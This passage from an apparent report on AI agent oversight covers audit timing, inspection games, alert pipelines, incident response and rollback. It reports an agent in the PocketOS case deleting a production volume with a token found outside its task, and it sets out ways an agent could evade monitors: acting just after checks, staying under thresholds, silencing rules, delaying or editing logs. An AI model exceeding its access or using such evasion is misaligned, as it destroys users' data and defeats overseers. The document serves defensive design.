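Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a similar service, with uptime monitoring that does not alert anyone by phone. Geomys runs this witness on the same machine as its production certificate logs, so the witness would be a poor choice for those logs. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* tests witnesses by sending a small checkpoint and verifying that a fresh signature comes back. A company that wants to treat a missing signature as an alarm would need to run a test like this on each of its witnesses.

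After each of these waits, a hash or an entry is in a safe place, but somebody still has to use it to check for tampering. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* states that turning on the integrity feature delivers the digests but does not validate the log files. The customer has to run a separate command or write a program to do that. Even when the notary designed by Koisser and Sadeghi detects that a device's entries fail a check, it only records the affected entries for a later investigation, which may begin weeks afterwards.

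*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that Chrome's developers use to check certificate logs continuously, testing in near real time for availability, consistency and missing certificates. Google can see from these tests whether the logs are working properly, but only a website's owner knows whether a particular certificate for that site should exist.

### The average wait for a check

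Suppose an auditor checks the log every I hours and recognises any harmful entry at once. If a harmful act is equally likely to happen at any time between two checks, it goes undetected for I/2 hours on average. An agent that knows the schedule will act just after a check, so its act goes undetected for almost I hours.

Auditors also miss things. Let each check catch the act with probability p, independently of the others. On average it takes 1/p checks to catch the act. The first comes after I/2 and each further one adds I, so the average wait is

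I/2 + I(1/p − 1) = I(1/p − 1/2).

If checks run every hour and each succeeds half the time, tampering goes undetected for an average of 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5 hours. If the agent acts just after a check, the average rises to two hours, which is the interval between checks divided by the probability that each succeeds.

| Interval I | Chance p of catching the act | Average wait, random timing | Average wait, acting just after a check |
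|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 9.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

An hourly check that catches one act in ten is barely better than a daily check that catches every act. The *Hearsay* experiments showed that a catch rate of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic, at least for a language model acting as auditor.

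The weak assumption here is that the checks are independent. If the same model reads the same entry every hour, it will probably make the same mistake every hour. If the auditor's rules don't cover a kind of act, p is zero for that act and the auditor will never detect it. Checking more often reduces random misses but does little about blind spots, so the company also needs a second auditor that works differently.

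A short average wait does not guarantee a timely check in a given incident. Suppose the harm becomes permanent after 30 minutes and the responders need 15. Then only a check within 15 minutes after the act helps. With hourly checks, a quarter of randomly timed acts are checked in time, and if p is 0.5, the company saves its data in one case out of eight. If the agent always acts just after a check, the next check comes too late and the company never saves its data.

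Delays from separate schedules also add up. Suppose CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour and the company's validation program also runs every hour, at an unrelated time. A record then waits an average of half an hour for its digest and another half hour for validation, and the total can approach two hours. Starting the program whenever a digest arrives removes the second wait without extra runs. Software can also read the log files before their digest exists, at some risk that an intruder has edited them.

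### Hiding the time of the check

If knowing the schedule helps the agent, the obvious response is to keep it secret. In 1982 the mathematician Diamond calculated how much secrecy can help. In the simplest version of his inspection game, there is always a check at the end of the period, and the inspector may add one hidden check earlier in the period. The violator chooses when to act, knowing how the inspector picks the time of the hidden check but not the time picked. Each check detects any violation that has already happened.

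If a company runs a full audit every midnight and an extra check every noon, an agent that acts just after either one has 12 hours until the next, half the time between full audits. Choosing the time of the extra check uniformly at random is no better against a clever agent, because one that acts just after midnight still has 12 hours on average until the next check.

The best method makes early checks less likely than later ones and never checks in the last part of the period. If the period runs from 0 to 1, the check time x has probability density 1/(1 − x) between 0 and 1 − 1/e, which is about 0.63. A program can do this by picking a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and checking at x = 1 − e^(−u). For the one-day period, the check happens between midnight and about 3:10 p.m.

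An act at time t waits x − t if the hidden check is still to come and 1 − t if it has already passed. Averaged over x, for any t up to 1 − 1/e, these two cases contribute

(1 − t)(1 + ln(1 − t)) − (1 − 1/e) + t

and

−(1 − t) ln(1 − t).

The logarithms cancel, and the sum is 1/e for any t. If the agent acts later than that, the wait for a check is shorter because the end of the period is closer. The agent therefore cannot raise the average wait above 1/e of the period, or about 0.37, which is 8 hours and 50 minutes out of 24. The company cannot guarantee a lower average, because the agent can randomise too. One good strategy for the agent is to act at the start of the period with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time, suitably weighted.

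So keeping the time of the check secret cuts the guaranteed wait by about a quarter compared with the check at noon. Adding a second check at a fixed time would require no calculation and would cut the wait by a third, to eight hours.

The gain depends on the agent being unable to see the check. An agent on the same server could notice the auditor's account logging in, the log file being opened, or a timer set for 14:20. If it can only tell when the hidden check has finished, it can act right afterwards, and the average wait rises to 0.63 of the period. If it learns the time in advance, it can choose the longer of the two gaps, and the average wait rises to about 0.67. Both are worse for the company than the predictable check at noon. A company that wants surprise checks should therefore run them on a copy of the log on another machine and draw the random times there.

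### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A published record can go unnoticed for much longer than any of these intervals. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which public logs recorded certificates but monitoring failed to catch them. Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company, and 1.1.1.1 is the address of its public resolver, which translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission.

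Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them. The first certificate dates from 18 February 2024, but the first public report in Cloudflare's timeline, a Hacker News post, dates from 1 September 2025. Two reports then reached Cloudflare through its vulnerability programme, and staff misjudged both. The security team learned of the problem from a mailing list on 3 September, 563 days after the first certificate, and even a 24-hour merge delay would account for only one of those days.

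Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It lists three failures in monitoring its own certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for the number of certificates it handles, so people could not keep up with manual review. Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had not turned them on for all its domains. The first failure made p zero for certificates issued to IP addresses, so checking every second instead of every hour would not have helped.

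The damage appears to have been slight. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not rule it out. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the public report, some within minutes. The other three stayed active until 4 September, one for 102 days. To exploit one, an attacker would have needed its key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft's default list of trusted certificate issuers included Fina, but the lists for Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

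The discovery was also partly luck. Browsers require proof that a certificate is in a log, but most programs that use a resolver do not, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them.

### Setting the interval from the speed of the harm

An hour or a day is a convenient interval for a computer system, but none of the systems above bases its interval on how fast an intruder could do damage. Nuclear inspectors start with how long the damage would take. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, estimates a *conversion time* for each material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary then sets standard timeliness goals for detecting a diversion, which are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor,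 three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

The agency asks only that detection time and conversion time agree in order of magnitude. It estimates a conversion time of seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form, so a diversion could succeed well inside the one-month detection goal. Inspectors still visit the most dangerous material most often because it leaves them the least time, and a company could rank its agent's permissions in the same way.

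If five independent checks each catch half of all harmful acts, together they catch about 97%. To fit five checks between the act and the last moment responders can start work, the interval between checks must be at most (T − R)/5. In the earlier server example, with backups kept for a day and an engineer who needs 15 minutes, the company should check at least every 4 hours and 45 minutes. If the agent can destroy the backups within ten minutes, T − R is negative, so no interval is short enough.

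European law does not require any such calculation. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Users must also monitor how the system operates. None of these articles specifies how often anyone must read the logs or requires a tamper-evident format.

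These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Sharif gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but by the date of his draft the EU had already postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once they apply, a company could lawfully delete its logs after six months. If the evidence in Cloudflare's case had been deleted after six months, the record of the first certificate would have been gone for about a year before anyone looked for it.

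## From a discrepancy to someone who can stop the agent

Finding a discrepancy in a log doesn't stop the agent that caused it. In most companies, the event first goes to a central monitoring system, where a detection rule (a stored query that searches incoming events for a suspicious pattern) has to run and match. The system may combine the match with related ones before it alerts a person. That person has to judge whether the alert is real, and then someone with the authority to stop the agent has to stop it. D ends when the person alerted reads the alert, so the time spent judging it and stopping the agent counts towards R.

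### Delivery and detection rules

The first two stages are automatic, and cloud providers publish delays for them. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes between a request to the platform and the delivery of its log entry, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. Microsoft gives 3 to 20 minutes for Azure's activity log, which records changes such as the deletion of a server, and usually 3 to 10 minutes for the logs of individual services.

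The delay at the next stage depends on how many events the rule needs. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, its monitoring service typically checks a single event within five minutes of arrival. A rule that connects several events, such as the opening of a password file followed by an administrator login, runs in batches. By default, it runs one to two hours after the events arrive, according to Google Cloud's *Understand rule run scheduling*.

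| Stage | Service | Published delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average |
| Delivery | Azure activity log | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Rule on one event | Google | Typically under 5 minutes after arrival |
| Rule on several events | Google | 1 to 2 hours after arrival; customers can choose 10-minute runs for patterns shorter than an hour |
| Scheduled rule | Microsoft Sentinel | Runs every 5 minutes to 14 days, plus 5 minutes |
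| Near-real-time rule | Microsoft Sentinel | Runs every minute, plus 2 minutes |

Suppose a company sets a Microsoft Sentinel rule to search the Azure activity log every five minutes. Sentinel starts each run five minutes late so that slow entries can arrive. An entry that takes three minutes to arrive produces an alert five to ten minutes after the event, and one that takes 20 minutes produces an alert after 20 to 25. If the rule searches only five minutes of events, it will miss the 20-minute entry. Sentinel's near-real-time rules, which run every minute with a built-in delay of two minutes, would produce an alert for the three-minute entry after five or six minutes. For the 20-minute entry, they would be no faster on average, because delivery accounts for nearly all of the delay.

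A late log entry can delay detection by much longer than the entry itself was delayed. In an example from Google Cloud, an event from 9:03 a.m. arrives an hour late and misses the first run of a rule that needs it. The service runs the rule again about four hours later, so the detection appears at around 2 p.m. An agent that could hold back a log for one hour might therefore gain five hours before it is detected.

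Rules that look for something missing are slow by design. Detecting the unapproved email in an earlier section would require such a rule, since it has to find an email with no matching approval. Google's service waits at least an hour before evaluating this kind of rule, so that a late approval does not cause a false alarm. The same wait would apply to a missing checkpoint, so a company that wants to notice one within ten minutes should use a small program of its own.

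### Combining signals and reaching a person

Companies accept the slower rules because one event seldom proves much. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 investigations, found that 87% of intrusions involved several parts of a company's systems, such as laptops, networks and cloud accounts. The evidence was often in the logs, but staff had to piece it together from unconnected sources. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this complaint because it sells products that connect those sources, but the complaint is believable because matching timestamps across even two systems is difficult.

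Grouping alerts can also hide one of them. Sentinel customers can group related alerts into a single incident, which by default stays open to new alerts for five hours. This saves reading time, but if an analyst has already ranked the incident as minor, a later alert about a deletion may join it and go unreviewed.

The human stages are slow, according to published figures. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey about security operations centres (SOCs, the teams that watch for alerts), reports that investigating one alert takes about 75 minutes on average. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of the alerts go uninvestigated.

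Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures *dwell time*, the time an intruder is present before anyone detects it. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outsider notified it in 34%, and the attacker notified it in the remaining 14%, usually to demand money. IBM reports longer times, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives as a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

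The two reports' figures differ partly because a few very long intrusions raise a mean much more than a median, and partly because the reports cover different organisations. Neither figure is a good estimate of D for an agent that deletes a database, because customers will soon complain. They are a better guide to harms that are hard to notice, such as copying records. The 64 days is also longer than it takes to stop one program, because containing a breach includes finding everything the intruder touched.

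Companies that sell detection or response services produced most of these numbers, and slow responses make their services look necessary. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks also mainly see incidents bad enough for someone to call them in, so attacks that staff stopped in five minutes are largely missing. Intrusions that nobody ever found are largely missing too, which biases the numbers in the opposite direction.

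Even with those doubts, the delays are long compared with how fast attackers move. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions Palo Alto Networks studied, attackers began taking data out within 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). An analyst who opened an alert at the moment of the break-in and took the average 75 minutes would finish after the attackers had started taking data.

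### What false alarms do to the delay

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 false alerts at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the agents also commit one harmful act a day and the rule always catches it, 1,000 of every 1,001 alerts are still false.

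With ten analysts instead of 21, the team can judge 480 alerts a day and the backlog grows by about 520. If they work through alerts in order, an alert that arrives after a week waits more than seven days, all of which counts towards D. If they instead skip whatever they cannot reach that day, about half of the alerts go unread, much as Fuchs describes, and the one that matters has slightly less than an even chance of being read.

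Having just enough staff is not sufficient either. Let one analyst be on duty at all times, able to handle 144 alerts a day at ten minutes each. If alerts arrive at random, the average wait before the analyst starts on one is

wait = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where S is the time per alert and ρ is the share of the analyst's time that alerts take up. At 72 alerts a day, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is five minutes. At 130 a day, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 45 minutes, even though the analyst keeps up. To hold the wait to five minutes with a million actions a day, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.007%, or one action in 14,000.

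A more sensitive rule can therefore lead the analyst to find fewer harmful acts. If a rule flags 90% of harmful acts but produces 1,000 alerts a day, she can read only 144 of them, and if she picks at random she finds about 13% of the harmful acts. If a stricter rule flags 60% and produces 100 alerts a day, she can read them all and finds 60%.

Most monitoring products let customers reduce the number of alerts by making detection less sensitive. In Microsoft Sentinel, a customer can set how many matching events trigger an alert. Microsoft gives the example of failed logins, where two or three in a minute suggest a forgotten password and a thousand suggest an automated attack. The count restarts each time the rule runs, so an agent that knows the threshold can stay just under it each time. A customer can also silence a rule for up to 24 hours after it fires. This spares analysts repeated alerts,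 but an agent could trigger the rule with something harmless and then do damage while the rule is silenced.

In *M-Trends 2026*, incident responders advise companies to treat minor alerts as critical because attackers now act on a break-in much faster (Kutscher, 2026). Many criminal groups now specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a second group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The reasoning is sound, but a team that already leaves half its alerts unread cannot treat them all as critical. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* found that false alarms were still the leading operational burden (Lemon, 2025).

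Hash checks on tamper-evident logs cover only tampering, but they should produce few false alarms apart from those caused by dropped entries and delivery faults. A company can therefore reasonably wake someone when a check fails.

### Whether AI-assisted triage helps

Triage means sorting alerts to decide which need attention first. Language models seem well suited to it because they can read an alert in seconds at any hour. In a survey by Prophet Security, which sells such a tool, users of AI estimated that it cut their investigation time by about a third on average, from 75 minutes to about 50.

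Other surveys are less encouraging. SOC staff surveyed by SANS (2025), a security training organisation, were less satisfied with AI and machine-learning tools than with any other technology they were asked about. A year later, SANS (2026) reported that 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into defined workflows. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations it studied had used AI agents for threat hunting, response and containment. Yet the law firm Baker Donelson (2026) pointed out that the average time to identify and contain a breach rose by 2.5%, the first increase after five years of improvement. Attackers were using AI too, so the increase does not show that the tools failed.

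Faster automated triage may leave people with more alerts to review. SC Media's *New 2026 Agentic SecOps Report* (2026), a promotional page for a white paper, describes a security operations center that used to process 200 alerts and make 50 decisions a day. With AI, it processes 2,000 alerts, closes 1,700 automatically and passes 300 to people, who decide no faster than before. The page says the burden tripled, but 300 is six times 50, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

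For the company with 1,000 false alerts, cutting each investigation by a third would still leave 111 analyst-hours of work a day. Closing 85% of the alerts automatically, as in SC Media's example, would leave 25 hours, which keeping one analyst on duty around the clock would almost cover. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from alerts that no person reads, and the company depends on the model not closing the real alert. Models missed many altered records in the *Hearsay* experiments, so the company should test the model on known cases before relying on it.

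### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. An ordinary software fault caused the trading, with no AI agent or tampering involved. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

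Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July its technicians installed new code on SMARS's servers, but one technician missed the last of the eight. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight disconnected the counter it relied on and didn't retest Power Peg.

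The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened, when Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. According to the SEC, the messages gave Knight an opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened, and including them in its monitoring could have prevented the whole event.

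At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders continuously. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Senior staff noticed at the open that large positions were building up in one account. D was therefore short, counted from the first bad trade, and R took up most of the 45 minutes.

R was so long for several reasons. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. No control connected the limit to SMARS, which kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those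 servers as well.

Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute. At that rate, someone who disconnected SMARS at 9:35 would have saved roughly $400 million. A tamper-evident log would have saved nothing, because the records were accurate and the people who needed to know about the trades could already see them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

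### What a response requires

The SEC's order says that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For an AI agent, the engineer on duty at two in the morning needs permission to stop it without calling a manager, and a written rule for when to do so. One simple rule compares costs. If a stop costs C, the harm from carrying on would cost L, and the alert is real with probability q, she should stop the agent when

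qL > C.

Suppose a stop costs €2,000 in lost work and the harm would cost €1 million. Stopping is worthwhile once q is above 0.2%. For a raw alert from the earlier example, with one real case in 1,001, q is only about 0.1%. But if a one-minute look rules out nine in ten of the false alarms, q rises to about 1%, and she should stop the agent at once and investigate afterwards. The full ten-minute investigation then no longer adds to R. Stopping the agent automatically would remove the one-minute look as well, but it has drawbacks that a later section examines.

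The stop command also has to reach everything the agent controls, since R ends only when the last copy stops. Ending the agent's main process leaves in place any programs it started on other machines, tasks it scheduled for later and accounts it created. The agent may also hold access tokens, strings that a program presents instead of a password. These can keep working after someone changes the password. Kutscher describes attackers who collect long-lived tokens and then use stolen keys to move from a software supplier into its customers' systems. In the opening example, the agent read a file of passwords, so the company would have to change every password in that file as well as disable the agent's account.

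This is hard to do quickly without an up-to-date list of which credentials the agent has and which it could have read. Many companies probably have no such list. IBM found that fewer than half of the organisations it studied were actively securing the accounts and keys used by software rather than people.

Finally, the responders' own tools have to be out of the agent's reach. Mandiant describes intruders who locked defenders out of their emergency accounts and disconnected backup systems, so that the planned response could not work. An agent with administrator rights could do the same, or just remove the engineer from the on-call list. Mandiant recommends managing critical systems over a separate channel with its own accounts, sending logs to a central store immediately, and raising an alert when a log stops unexpectedly. The control that stops the agent should be on that separate channel,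 under accounts the agent has no permission to change.

When a company runs a drill to measure its response time, it should include a spare token and a harmless copy of the agent running on a second machine, and keep timing until both have stopped working.

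## Which actions can be undone, and how quickly an agent takes them

Stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has already done. The damage time T, after which nobody can undo the harm, depends on what someone needs to reverse the action and how long that remains available.

| Action | What reversal needs | What ends the chance to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | A clean copy from before the change | The last clean copy expires or the agent overwrites it |
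| Deleting data | A backup the agent could not reach | The backup expires |
| Stealing credentials | Revoking them | The thief uses them, since revocation only blocks later use |
| Altering a build system | A rebuild from trusted sources | Customers install an altered program |
| Making a payment | The cooperation of the recipient or a bank | The recipient withdraws the money or moves it on |
| Disclosing data | Nothing restores the secrecy | An outsider receives the data |
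| Copying a model to an outside machine | Nothing guarantees that every copy is gone | The transfer finishes |

(A build system is the software that turns source code into the finished programs a company ships.)

Changed files can be harder to restore than deleted ones because the change can go unnoticed. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent quietly alters some customer balances. After a month, every remaining backup contains the wrong balances. If the agent had deleted the whole table, people would have complained within the hour, while good backups still existed.

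When an agent takes several actions, the company has to respond within the shortest time limit among them. For example, if the agent copies the customer database to an outside address and then deletes the original, the company can restore the database from a backup but can't make the copied data private again.

Researchers have proposed similar classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes ranging from those that change nothing to those that are irreversible, and counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates actions that the company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. The company assigns these labels when it writes its policy, before the agent acts. This is sensible, but a label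 can be wrong if the company misunderstands its own backups, as one small company did in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

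The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

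The agent deleted the volume with one request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Crane found that the backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails while drivers arrived to collect cars.

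On 27 April, PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted that Railway, the hosting company, had recovered the data (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer is back up "with all their data". Because the two agree, press reports of a permanent loss are out of date. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Both match Crane's first post.

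Neither statement identifies the copy that Railway restored. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who have not set up backups. He also says that the agent's request made the ordinary backups look unavailable, which suggests that some of them still existed. Whichever copy it was, PocketOS recovered because the agent's request had not destroyed it. Crane had not known he could count on such a copy, and Railway did not restore it until the third day.

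The recovery also didn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. If a business needs its records to serve customers at the counter, part of the harm becomes permanent as soon as the first customer arrives and the records are missing, however good the backup is.

Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the same rescue in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, but didn't get it. A command inside the database had erased its contents and left the volume intact. The accepted reply explained that Railway has safeguards against the deletion of a volume but can't reverse individual database commands unless the customer has made backups. An agent with the database password could have done the same to PocketOS, and Railway might then have been unable to help.

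A company should therefore keep at least one backup under an account whose credentials the agent doesn't have and couldn't find. It should also test that backup. In its guide to database backups, Railway tells customers to practise restoring one into a scratch database and to time the restore.

### A time budget for nine seconds and for several hours

Suppose a log entry arrives after five minutes, the average for AWS CloudTrail, and an engineer needs another 30 minutes to read the alert, decide that it is real and revoke the agent's access. Then

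D + R = 5 + 30 = 35 minutes = 2,100 seconds,

which is 233 times the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. The estimate is generous to the defenders, since it leaves out the delay of the detection rule and any backlog of alerts. Even an engineer who decided within one minute would bring the total down only to six minutes, 40 times too long.

Strictly, T began before those nine seconds, when the agent started looking for a token. Crane does not say how long the search took. An alert when an unfamiliar program first uses a token would not have helped, because the first use was the deletion.

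The same 35-minute response can be fast enough against a slower action. Suppose an agent is copying a 500-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The transfer takes about 67 minutes, so an engineer alerted at the start can stop it a little over halfway through. The part already copied should be of little use without the rest. If the agent were copying customer records instead, about half of them would have leaked, and that could not be undone.

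If an intrusion takes four hours to do permanent harm, a preparatory step has to trigger the alert within the first 3 hours and 25 minutes. If the only matching rule is for the last step, the company is no better off than PocketOS was.

Lengthening T can help far more than speeding up the engineer. Customers already had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through Railway's website, but the request the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since given that request the same 48-hour period. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, this raises T from nine seconds to 48 hours, of which 35 minutes is about 1%.

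Two days can still be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon, the period ends on Sunday afternoon, before an office that closes at weekends looks at anything. The company also has to be sure that the agent's token cannot end the period early. (A later section covers deliberate delays before an action takes effect.)

### Building undo into the agent's software

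*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the code beforehand, so the agent should act first and a person should validate the outcome. For this to be safe, the person needs a way to undo the action or, if it can't be undone, a limit on the damage.

Their prototype, GoEx, handles undo in different ways for different actions:

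- For a request to an outside service, it looks up a matching reverse request, such as deleting a Slack message after sending one. If it has no match on file, it asks a language model to write one and records whether it worked.
- For a database, it can ask a model for a reversing command, which may be wrong. It can also keep the database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the changes. That guarantees a clean reversal, but it slows the database down and can make other users wait.
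- For files, it can use Git, a program that stores earlier versions.

The database option can guarantee an undo because the change is not final while the user reviews it. Patil and colleagues accept that an e-mail can't be recalled after a short time, and for such actions they restrict which accounts the agent can use. They describe a design but report no recovery rates. Their argument also holds only if the person looks before the undo expires, so a company that checks results weekly can't rely on an undo that lasts a day.

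Later systems can restore an agent's own workspace with little overhead. *Planarian* (2026) saves a snapshot after each of the agent's tool calls. Its evaluation replayed the same recorded agent steps with different snapshot methods. Planarian added 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks, against 20% for full snapshots. On 16 software-configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, against 59%. An earlier design, *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), had an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. With overhead as low as Planarian's, a company has little reason not to take a snapshot after every step.

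A snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent tools restore only the files. A program the agent started then keeps running with data from before the restore in its memory, and may write that data back to disk. Common file-system snapshots take 10 to 100 milliseconds but leave out running programs. Snapshots of a small virtual machine include them and take 0.2 to 2 seconds.

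For actions outside the workspace, several systems use the *saga*, a database technique from 1987. It splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight that the step booked. After a failure, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the job, and STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a list of the executed actions to reverse.

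*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) shifts most of this work from the model to software that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software first retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works back through the log, cancelling each completed step. On complex problems from two benchmarks, it was 1.5 to 8 times better in time and model usage than recovery run by a language model. Those figures measure efficiency, and they come from tasks where tools failed but nobody was trying to do harm.

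If RAC cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool changed nothing. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification. It would be dangerous in a case like PocketOS, where the agent sent its request with a general-purpose command that can do almost anything and so has no fixed compensating action. RAC also needs a complete log, because it cannot undo a step that the log omits. An agent that can edit the log can keep RAC from undoing its actions by deleting their entries.

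### How often agents recover

Few projects have measured recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test here. It had agents carry out business tasks such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. It ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault, so that it could count recoveries only among agents that had managed the task without the fault. In the main study, the outside service carried out the request but its confirmation never arrived, so the agent had to work out whether the payment had gone through.

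Across 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 tasks, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they did, they also recovered from the fault in the paired run 46.7% of the time. Simply resending the request caused a duplicate, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of the trials that used this method.

The most effective remedy required support from the outside service. The agent can attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each request so that the service recognises and ignores repeats. Three of the 12 tasks used services that supported these keys, and on those three every capable agent recovered with no duplicates. For wire transfers, recovery rose from 65% to 100%. Over all 12 tasks, it rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and the range of statistical uncertainty included no improvement.

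The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger agents may do better, though Sah and colleagues also tested commercial models and found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. But a lost confirmation is an accident that the agent is trying to fix, so the 46.7% is little evidence of how often a company could reverse deliberate damage.

Agents also rarely restore an earlier state unless told to. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen did so unprompted less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit recovery strategies helped general-purpose models much more than open models trained specifically for such tasks, possibly because that training shows agents only how to move forward through a task.

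These results favour putting the undo function outside the agent, in software with its own permissions. Abdelwahab adds the practical reason that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it.

### When an effect has left the system

A party can reliably undo an action when it controls both the action and its reversal. A company can restore its own files without asking anyone. But once an agent has sent a message to another company, that company's server holds a copy, and the sender can only ask the company to delete it. Even if the recipient agrees, the sender cannot verify that nobody read, forwarded or backed up the message first.

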